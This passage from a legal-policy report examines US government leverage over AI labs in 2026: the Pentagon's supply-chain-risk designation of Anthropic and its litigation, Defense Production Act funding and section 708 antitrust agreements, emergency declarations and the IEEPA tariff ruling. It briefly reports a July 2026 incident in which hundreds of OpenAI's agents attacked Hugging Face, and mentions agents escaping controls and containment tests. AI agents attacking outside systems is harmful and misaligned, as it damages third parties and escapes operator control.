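Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and objected that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Her concern that the ruling is too broad seems justified. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading almost any of them could count as manipulating its own product. Their remaining protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that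 no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, and the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply-chain risk.

The courts disagreed about the meaning of supply-chain risk because they were applying different statutes, but that doesn't explain why they disagreed about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Lin's account fits Michael's memo better, because the memo lists the company's public statements among its reasons. However, Lin was also judging a boycott and a government-wide ban. If Anthropic had refused quietly, the Pentagon might well still have removed Claude from its own systems, but it is much harder to believe that it would have told every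 defense contractor to stop dealing with the company.

The due process rulings also conflict. The D.C. Circuit majority thought prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough because of the urgency created by a war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. In August the same court had held in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon must normally hear from a company before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision and found no comparable urgency.

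### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It argues that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

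Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November and apparently still was in early December. Neither side has announced a settlement.

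Lin's permanent injunction remains in effect against the two posts and the section 3252 designation. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors may have to identify, report and remove any Anthropic products they use in that work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises them to treat the order as a current obligation.

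### Treating a supplier as both dangerous and essential

Hegseth had earlier threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, and Lin counted that threat against him. The threat contradicts the designation if the danger is sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to build a military system.

The threat and the designation are easier to reconcile if the danger is dependence on a supplier. An army that relies heavily on one supplier has more reason to worry about that supplier's conditions, and might reasonably try to remove the conditions before it tries to remove the supplier. This reasoning would not satisfy section 3252 as Lin read it, but it fits FASCSA as Katsas read it, because he considered what a supplier does to a product and not whether the supplier is hostile.

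Neither reading fully explains the government's conduct after the designation. Hegseth planned to use Claude for up to six more months, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban. The Pentagon could fairly say that it needed a transition because replacing a model takes time, but that makes it harder to explain why it could not have given Anthropic 30 days to respond. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it.

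### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of sanctions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these estimates.

Most of that loss would have come from customers other than the Pentagon. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the projected loss was at least 20 times as large. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the sanctions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

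The surviving FASCSA designation should cost Anthropic much less, because it doesn't restrict civilian agencies or contractors' private business. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown by the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company. But the injunction never covered the FASCSA designation, which stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can survive the narrower ban.

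### How other labs responded

OpenAI said that its Pentagon agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's and also ruled out high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein doubt that the published terms add much to "all lawful use", because the terms refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If they are right, the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits and reject Anthropic's without contradiction, because it controlled OpenAI's limits.

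Many people in the industry supported Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for it in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, and 38 people working on AI told the California court that the sanctions would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief in Washington. One of them, CCIA, later criticized the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for increasing uncertainty among contractors.

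### What exclusion can force

Exclusion can remove a model from government systems quickly and make contractors choose between that model and their Pentagon work. Officials may also be able to pressure contractors in ways that a court order cannot easily stop. Lin noted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, so it could enforce the boycott by quietly declining to hire companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A contractor that lost a bid for this reason might never be able to prove it.

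The power is much less useful for getting a model. A designation does not require a lab to hand over its weights, retrain its model, change its terms or keep serving the government, and the lab can still train models and sell them to other customers. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon lost a product that Hegseth had praised. Officials have more leverage when they threaten exclusion than after they impose it, especially against a smaller lab that depends on federal work. Once they have excluded a company, they have to offer to lift the exclusion if they want anything more from it.

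## Funding capacity and coordinating competing companies

Two parts of the DPA let officials offer incentives to AI labs. Title III lets them pay companies to expand capacity needed for national defense. Section 708 lets them sponsor an agreement among competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. A lab can decline either offer, but if it accepts, officials can attach conditions that they could not impose by order.

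### How Title III money works

| Tool | What the government does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee (section 301) | Promises to repay a private lender if the borrower does not | The agency must first determine that the statute's conditions are met |
| Loan (section 302) | Lends to the company directly | Only where private lenders will not lend on reasonable terms, and only if Congress has provided budget authority in advance |
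| Purchase or purchase commitment (section 303) | Buys a product or service, or promises to buy it later | Ten years at most |
| Subsidy (section 303) | Pays producers to keep up the supply of materials | Only for high-cost sources of raw materials or a temporary rise in transport costs |
| Equipment (section 303) | Installs government-owned equipment in a private plant | The President must determine that it will aid the national defense |

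Subsidies would not cover computing, but the other four tools could. The "industrial resources" that Title III of the DPA supports include services, so rented computing fits more easily under Title III than under the seizure law in section 18.

Before the government signs a section 303 contract, the President must determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time, and that the contract is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. The President cannot delegate this decision and must also notify the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees of the shortfall the contract is meant to fix.

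Further limits apply once the total committed to a single shortfall exceeds $50 million, even if no single contract does. If officials had already committed $40 million to relieve a shortage of secure computing, another $15 million would take them over the threshold. The President must then notify the two committees and wait 30 days before making a loan. For actions under section 303, Congress must also pass a law authorizing the larger amount, according to the Congressional Research Service.

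The President can waive these limits during a national emergency, or by determining that he must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Presidents waive them fairly often, and Donald Trump did so in each of his April 2026 determinations on energy. Section 302 joins the two grounds with "and", while section 303 uses "or", so a challenger could argue that a large loan requires both. H.R. 7688 would abolish the waiver.

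Money is a firmer limit. Title III spending comes from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. Under section 304, the fund can carry no more than $750 million into the next fiscal year, excluding money already committed or appropriated that year. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic. It last made a large contribution in July 2025, adding $1 billion that Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes as a "piggy bank" for projects such as a gas pipeline to New York. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, which would allow much larger deals.

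### Shares in return for money

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company's filings cite section 303, and the purchase put the Pentagon on course to become its largest shareholder. The Pentagon could convert the stock into ordinary shares at $30.03 each:

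$400,000,000 ÷ $30.03 = about 13.3 million shares

The Pentagon also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. The shares from both would equal about 15 percent of the company's existing shares. If the share price rose to $60, the 13.3 million shares would be worth about $800 million, twice what it paid.

The Pentagon also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for the rare earths that go into strong magnets. If the market price were $60 a kilogram, the government would owe $50 million on every 1,000 metric tons.

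The stock purchase alone was eight times the $50 million threshold, so it needed a waiver or an act of Congress. It is also unclear whether section 303 allows the government to buy shares. The section lets the President buy "an industrial resource or a critical technology item", and a share in a mining company is neither. The government's better argument is that the section also lets him "make provision" for developing production capabilities, and companies often sell shares to pay for new plants. No court seems to have ruled on the question. Some members of Congress gave the deal tentative support, while others asked for its legal basis.

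The government's stake in Intel came from a different law. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion, for roughly 10 percent of the company. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had been awarded under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a program for making military chips. The "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto some company decisions, came from the foreign-investment review of Nippon Steel's takeover. Officials could not use either route with a lab that had no federal grants and no foreign buyer.

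### A Title III deal for a secure data center

The President would struggle to justify funding an ordinary commercial data center under Title III, which requires him to determine that industry could not provide the capacity in time. Labs and cloud companies already raise private money to build these data centers. He would have a stronger case for a data center built to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing model weights, because commercial customers may not pay for the isolated networks and extra guards.

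Suppose the government guarantees a cloud company $3 per accelerator-hour for ten years on 30,000 accelerators at such a site. The accelerators would supply 262.8 million accelerator-hours a year. If the market price fell to $2, the government would owe $262.8 million a year, or about $2.6 billion if the price stayed there for the whole term. Officials must record a contingent liability like this as an obligation of the fund, so they could not sign the deal before finding the money. The fund's $750 million carry-over would cover less than three years of payments.

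In return, the government could ask for:

- security standards and regular inspections;
- a share of the capacity for military work;
- a ban on foreign tenants;
- early access to models that labs train at the site;
- shares in the company, if section 303 allows them.

Officials could also buy the accelerators and install them in the private data center. 30,000 of them would cost $1.05 billion, as in the earlier chipmaker example. The government would own those machines, so it could control them without seizing anything. It would still need a contract with a lab to run the lab's model on them.

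Officials could write "any lawful use" into a Title III contract, and a lab that needed the money might accept terms that Anthropic refused. The First Amendment limits the conditions officials could attach. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health groups to adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of funding. By analogy, officials could set rules for the secure data center but could not require the lab to endorse their AI policy everywhere else.

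### How competitors make a voluntary agreement

Competing companies that agree to limit output or divide up a market can face criminal charges and private lawsuits for triple damages. Section 708 gives them a defense if they follow this procedure:

1. The President finds a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then delegate the rest of the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
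2. At least ten days before approaching companies, the official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and gets the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The sponsoring department must have rules for making and carrying out agreements, which also need the Attorney General's approval.
4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The chair sends both agencies a verbatim transcript.
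5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.

An agreement lasts five years and is renewable. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor it and can inspect the companies' records. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end it at any time, and the companies lose the defense for anything they do afterward.

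The defense covers both federal and state antitrust law, and it works against private plaintiffs. A company has to prove that it followed the rules and that its actions fell within the agreement. The company loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Companies can also use the agreement as a defense to some breach-of-contract claims that arise during an emergency.

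### The pandemic, nuclear and munitions agreements

The FTC's example of how Section 708 works is an agreement to make ships available to the Pentagon in a military emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the DPA defines national defense broadly enough to include responding to national emergencies. During the pandemic, FEMA sponsored an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies, which took effect in August 2020. The companies were still meeting under it a year later, and FEMA (2021) gave notice of two sessions that September.

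The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* set out the Office of Nuclear Energy's own rules in August 2025. The Justice Department then published the required finding on competition in the Federal Register as *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. The resulting consortium had approved plans of action by April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Announces Hybrid Meeting on Defense Production Act Consortium Progress* (2026). An AI agreement that needed new rules might therefore take most of a year.

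Trump began the process for munitions on 11 June 2026. In his memorandum, published in the Federal Register (2026), he found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might impair the supply of munitions and missiles, and he gave Pete Hegseth the power to make agreements. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, as saying the aim was to let suppliers "work together, essentially collude". He wanted to bring every maker of solid rocket motors into one room and ask how the Pentagon should approach a market that 10 to 12 companies now want to supply. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it was unclear how the arrangement would work. The memorandum did not itself protect suppliers, who still had to develop an agreement under the rules and win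 the Attorney General's approval.

### Sharing security information among labs

Labs could use section 708 to warn each other about attempts to steal weights, new ways around safeguards, or AI agents that escape their controls. A finding that hostile governments were targeting the labs would probably be enough to invoke it, since national defense under the DPA includes homeland security. The sponsor can close meetings that would reveal classified information or trade secrets.

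Labs may not need section 708 to exchange warnings. A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC says that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it a useful model for AI. But the statement does not bind private plaintiffs. Labs could seek reassurance in other ways, but Just Security notes that FTC advisory opinions and Justice Department reviews often take months, and that the notification process for joint research generally doesn't suit informal collaboration. A section 708 agreement is no faster to set up, but once it exists, labs can exchange new warnings under it without seeking approval for each one.

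### Agreeing on the pace of development

An agreement to slow down is riskier for the labs, because courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to restrict output without hearing their reasons. Lawfare explains that a pause could look like such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing safe harbors give only partial protection. Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former Justice Department policy director, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of about shared safety protocols.

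On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the labs to coordinate, with the government's help, on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver, which he considered unnecessary (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Press accounts describe a new waiver or exemption rather than a section 708 agreement, which would need no new law.

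It is less clear whether slowing down would help "provide for the national defense". Until 2009, section 708 agreements had to serve defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". That wording would have ruled out most slowdowns, but Congress removed it. The labs could now argue that a slowdown protects critical infrastructure, citing the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An opponent would reply that the DPA as a whole exists to increase supply, and that a slowdown could deny the military better models while Chinese labs caught up.

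The agreement's terms would matter a great deal. If each lab agreed not to train a successor until outside evaluators had confirmed that it could contain its current model, the labs could tie each delay to a specific danger. If they agreed to cap everyone's growth in computing power at 50 percent a year, the Attorney General would have trouble finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. A court would probably accept a well-supported finding for the containment test, but the cap seems much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

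The labs could not start the process themselves, because the defense covers only agreements that the President initiates. Trump has dismissed their safety concerns as a "hoax", so a section 708 slowdown looks unlikely while he is in office. The participants must also be reasonably representative of the industry. That would be difficult to achieve without Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg has not endorsed a coordinated slowdown. The defense also would not protect the labs under foreign law, and the European Commission has fined carmakers for agreeing not to exceed legal requirements on emissions technology.

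A President who did support a slowdown would gain considerable influence over the labs. His officials would chair the drafting meetings and inspect the companies' records, and they could end the agreement at any time. If they ended it in June, a lab that kept to the agreed pace in July would again risk an antitrust suit, which it could avoid by resuming full speed.

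## How far emergency statutes have been stretched since 2025

Donald Trump has declared national emergencies faster in his second term than any other recent President, and has used some emergency laws in ways no President had tried before. None of the declarations appears to be about AI, but forecasters can learn from them how his officials choose a statute and what they do when a court rejects its use.

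### How many emergencies

Counts of declared national emergencies usually come from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list that begins with Iran in 1979. Michigan Public (2025) used the center's data to compare recent Presidents in June 2025, by which time Trump had declared eight emergencies in his second term. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein (2025) of the Brennan Center counted nine in the term's first eight months. The total reached ten by the end of the year.

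| President | Emergencies declared | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 14 in eight years | 1.8 |
| Barack Obama | 12 in eight years | 1.5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 13 in four years | 3.3 |
| Joe Biden | 11 in four years | 2.8 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 10 in 2025 | About 10 |

Between 1981 and January 2025, Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to an analysis of the same data in The Spokesman-Review. Trump passed that number in less than five months. The pace then slowed. He declared two more in the rest of 2025 and another, over Cuba, in January 2026.

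The count is a rough guide, because many declarations only impose IEEPA sanctions on a foreign government, which Presidents of both parties do routinely. Emergency powers outside IEEPA matter more to an American company. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) found that Trump issued roughly as many non-IEEPA emergency orders in one year as any predecessor this century did in a whole presidency. Diamond's data cover executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so they miss agency actions, as he points out, and may include orders that mention an emergency without using much power. The increase is too large for the method to explain all of it.

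### The main uses

| Problem claimed | Power used | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China | Tariffs under IEEPA | Poorly. The tariffs fell on lawful goods, and IEEPA does not authorize tariffs |
| Large and persistent trade deficits | Tariffs under IEEPA on almost every country | Tariffs do affect imports, but the deficits were decades old and the legal defect was the same |
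| Too little energy production | Faster permits, support for coal plants, a waiver of DPA limits | Partly. Demand was rising, but the administration also obstructed wind power |
| Dependence on foreign minerals | DPA Title III money | Well for rare earths, less well for gold |
| Too little gas and grid capacity | DPA Title III money | Within the DPA's definition of national defense, though consumer prices were also a motive |
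| High fuel prices | DPA money for refineries | Poorly in the short term |

Trump declared the energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies have relied on it to scale back environmental reviews and keep old coal plants open. The declaration had some basis, since data centers were adding to electricity demand, but the order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar power. According to Diamond, the President's hostility to renewables contributed to the loss of $35 billion in planned clean energy investment and at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025. A government would not normally turn away new supply if it believed the country was dangerously short of power. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

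He also used the energy emergency to waive the DPA's limits on Title III deals. Any declared emergency is enough for this waiver, so a court has almost no standard for judging it. A President could arguably cite the energy emergency to waive the same limits for a secure data center, without declaring an emergency over AI.

In March 2025, Executive Order 14241 directed Title III money toward domestic mining, and in July the Pentagon invested in MP Materials, a rare earth producer. The military needs rare earths for missiles and aircraft, and China dominates their processing. The order also covers gold and potash (a fertilizer ingredient), which are harder to connect to defense.

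In April 2026 Trump issued determinations that natural gas capacity and grid equipment were essential to the national defense. Roll Call reports that the Energy Department then set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The $42 million for the gas pipeline to New York brings the total to as much as $592 million. Officials announced the pipeline and power line grants beside Republican congressmen in contested races, weeks before the November elections.

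The October 2026 use of the DPA for petroleum had the weakest connection to its stated purpose. With gasoline at $4.29 a gallon and diesel at $6.32, Trump said he would use the act to spend $150 million on increasing fuel production. The Energy Department promised millions of extra gallons a day. Five million gallons is about 119,000 barrels, or 0.8 percent of the 14.8 million barrels of gasoline and distillate fuel that American refineries already make daily. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* expected little effect on prices, because the country already produces more of both fuels than it uses and the world market sets the price of oil. Refineries also take months to restart idle units.

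All of these DPA measures offered companies money. The administration used the Federal Power Act, not the DPA, to force power plants to keep running, so its energy policy is little evidence of how it would use the DPA to compel an AI lab.

### The tariff cases

No President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the 48 years before Trump did. On 1 February 2025 he announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs. On 2 April he declared another emergency, over trade deficits, and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners. Later increases temporarily raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

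Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade and won. The Federal Circuit appeals court upheld that result in August 2025 by seven votes to four, calling the tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven in the majority would have held that IEEPA allows no tariffs at all. Two other small businesses won in a district court in Washington, D.C. The courts suspended their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying the tariffs.

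On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Roberts answered that IEEPA lists nine things a President may do, such as "prohibit" and "direct and compel", and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The clause containing "regulate" and "importation" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

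Kavanaugh and the government argued that a President who can ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that tariffs differ from the powers IEEPA grants "in kind, not degree" because they raise revenue.

Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no earlier President had found this power in IEEPA and that the government expected the tariffs to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. They also refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power, while Barrett sees it as a way of finding the most natural reading of a law in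 context, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He pointed out that Richard Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, that a court had upheld it based on the wording of an earlier statute, and that Congress had then reused that wording in IEEPA. He found it odd that a President could block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Thomas added in a separate dissent that Congress may constitutionally hand over its tariff power.

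Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might not restrain Presidents much, because other statutes allow tariffs. On the day of the decision, Trump imposed a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which nobody had used for tariffs before. Section 122 permits a surcharge for up to 150 days to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". The government's lawyers had told the Federal Circuit that it had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. A divided Court of International Trade held the new tariff unlawful on 7 May, but the Federal Circuit suspended that ruling. The tariff expired in July, and the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act for tariffs on 60 economies, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*. *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that importers filed a proposed class action in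 December over the Section 122 tariff.

Mondaq's *Importers Continue To Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds* notes that Trump also left the underlying emergencies in force. He kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty exemption for packages worth up to $800, even though an importer had already challenged that use in court. After losing one power in February, the administration preserved most of its policy by citing a different law.

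### What the ruling means for an order on AI

The ruling would not stop an IEEPA order that barred a lab from serving customers in a named country, because the order would be based on the word "prohibit" in the statute. The majority described IEEPA's powers as including control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which would include a lab with foreign subscribers. To challenge the order, the lab would have to rely on the act's other limits, such as the exception for informational materials.

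If the President let a lab sell abroad only after it paid the Treasury 10 percent of its foreign revenue, the lab could argue that the charge was really a tax, and perhaps an unconstitutional tax on exports. A license that required passing a safety test would be easier to defend, because it would raise no money and IEEPA lets the President act by means of "licenses".

The DPA is harder to attack with this argument, because Title I expressly grants the power to compel. A lab would do better to argue that the order demanded something the statute doesn't cover. A court that read "allocate" as closely as Roberts read "regulate" might decide that the word does not cover retraining a model or stopping all frontier development.

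The major questions doctrine could matter more in a DPA case than it did in the tariff case. Kavanaugh's group declined to apply it there partly because tariffs concern foreign trade, but its members have applied it to domestic programs. They could join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, so six justices might require clear authorization before a President used the DPA to run the AI industry. The government would answer that national defense deserves the same deference as foreign affairs, and that its routine use of rated orders shows the basic power is not new. That history supports an order for computing time much more strongly than an order to remove a model's safeguards.

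### Two readings of the record

On one reading of the record, the administration will use old statutes against any company that resists it. Within hours, its lawyers replaced IEEPA with a statute they had previously said did not fit. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, and the Pentagon excluded the company when it refused. In June, Commerce applied an untested interpretation of export law, which led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide.

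People who expect voluntary arrangements can point to the administration's treatment of the AI industry as a whole. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, and his own June order on frontier models provides for voluntary testing. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called its standards "morally binding". It commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

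A signatory that broke its word could still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is also one of its leaders, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it.

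The two readings are compatible. The administration has asked the industry for voluntary commitments and used coercion against one company after a dispute or a security scare. If that pattern holds, the administration is more likely to threaten a single lab or send it a confidential letter than to declare an emergency over AI. The evidence is thin, though, because both cases of coercion involved Anthropic. Another lab might have given in sooner or had better relations with the White House.

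Trump can also pressure a company without citing any law. In November 2026, he and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so 11 days after Huang resigned.

### How Congress has responded

Congress has voted several times on ending Trump's emergencies but has not ended any of them. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution against the energy emergency by 52 votes to 47. In April it voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, with four Republicans in favor, and later that month a resolution on the worldwide tariffs failed on a tie. The Senate passed three more resolutions in October 2025, on Brazil, Canada and the worldwide tariffs, none with more than 52 votes.

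House leaders avoided similar votes for most of a year by passing rules that stopped days from counting toward the statutory deadline for a vote. In February 2026, nine days before the Supreme Court ruled, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need some Republican votes in both chambers. But a majority in one chamber can refuse to fund a program, a power that Kavanaugh stressed in his dissent. Democrats could use it against the Pentagon's request for more DPA money, or demand limits on Title I in return for extending the act. Withholding money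 would do less to stop an export-control letter, which costs almost nothing to send.

Incoming congressional leaders have so far talked mostly about investigations. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on 1 December, promised to investigate both Nvidia's leadership and the administration. Senator Ed Markey joked that officials would have to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues' list of subjects that lawmakers have promised to examine includes AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House, but not emergency powers. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

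New legislation could also give the government clearer powers. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand reporting on safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. This would give reporting a firmer legal basis than section 705 of the DPA does. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, a power that none of the older statutes clearly grants.

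## Contesting an order and claiming compensation

Until Congress passes a law of that kind, a lab that considers an order unlawful has to contest it under existing rules. It can ask a court to block the order, or obey and claim compensation afterward. A court is much more likely to block an order that exceeds the government's powers than one that merely costs the lab a great deal.

### The first days after an order arrives

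The lab's lawyers need to find out immediately which statute the order cites, who signed it and when. The answers determine which court can hear the case and how much time the lab has. A federal district court can hear a challenge to a DPA order, for example, while only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA exclusion. If the letter cites no statute, the lab can ask for one. An official who can't name a law has probably made only a request, which the lab can refuse without committing a crime.

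Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments or exceptions* (1984), a company that asks Commerce to adjust a rated order must show that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position don't suffer, or that its result is contrary to the DPA's intent. The company must keep complying while Commerce considers the request and any appeal, unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing. Commerce only has to decide an appeal within "a reasonable time". The Transportation Department's parallel rules, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, give the department five working days to decide an appeal, or one if it concerns emergency preparedness.

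The lab probably doesn't have to use this process before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company suing under the Administrative Procedure Act can skip an agency appeal unless a statute requires it, or the agency's rules both require it and suspend the decision during the appeal. Commerce's rules do not suspend the order. Filing a hardship request at the same time as a lawsuit could weaken the lawsuit, because the government could argue that Commerce had not yet made a final decision for a court to review.

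A lab that complies under protest while it seeks a temporary restraining order should put its protest in writing and reject the government's terms, so that the government can't later argue that the lab agreed to them. Complying under protest works for an order to supply computing time, which the lab can stop supplying if it wins, but works badly for an order to hand over model weights, which it can't take back. A lab ordered to hand over weights needs a court ruling before the deadline. Without one, it could refuse and leave the government to seek an injunction, but its executives would risk prosecution if the court upheld the order.

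| Step | What the lab can get | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Commerce | An exception or adjustment | Five weeks or more, plus any appeal |
| Temporary restraining order | A pause of up to 14 days, normally renewable once | Hours to days |
| Preliminary injunction | A pause until the case ends | Weeks |
| Final judgment | A ruling on whether the order is lawful | Months, or years with appeals |
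| Court of Federal Claims | Money | Years |

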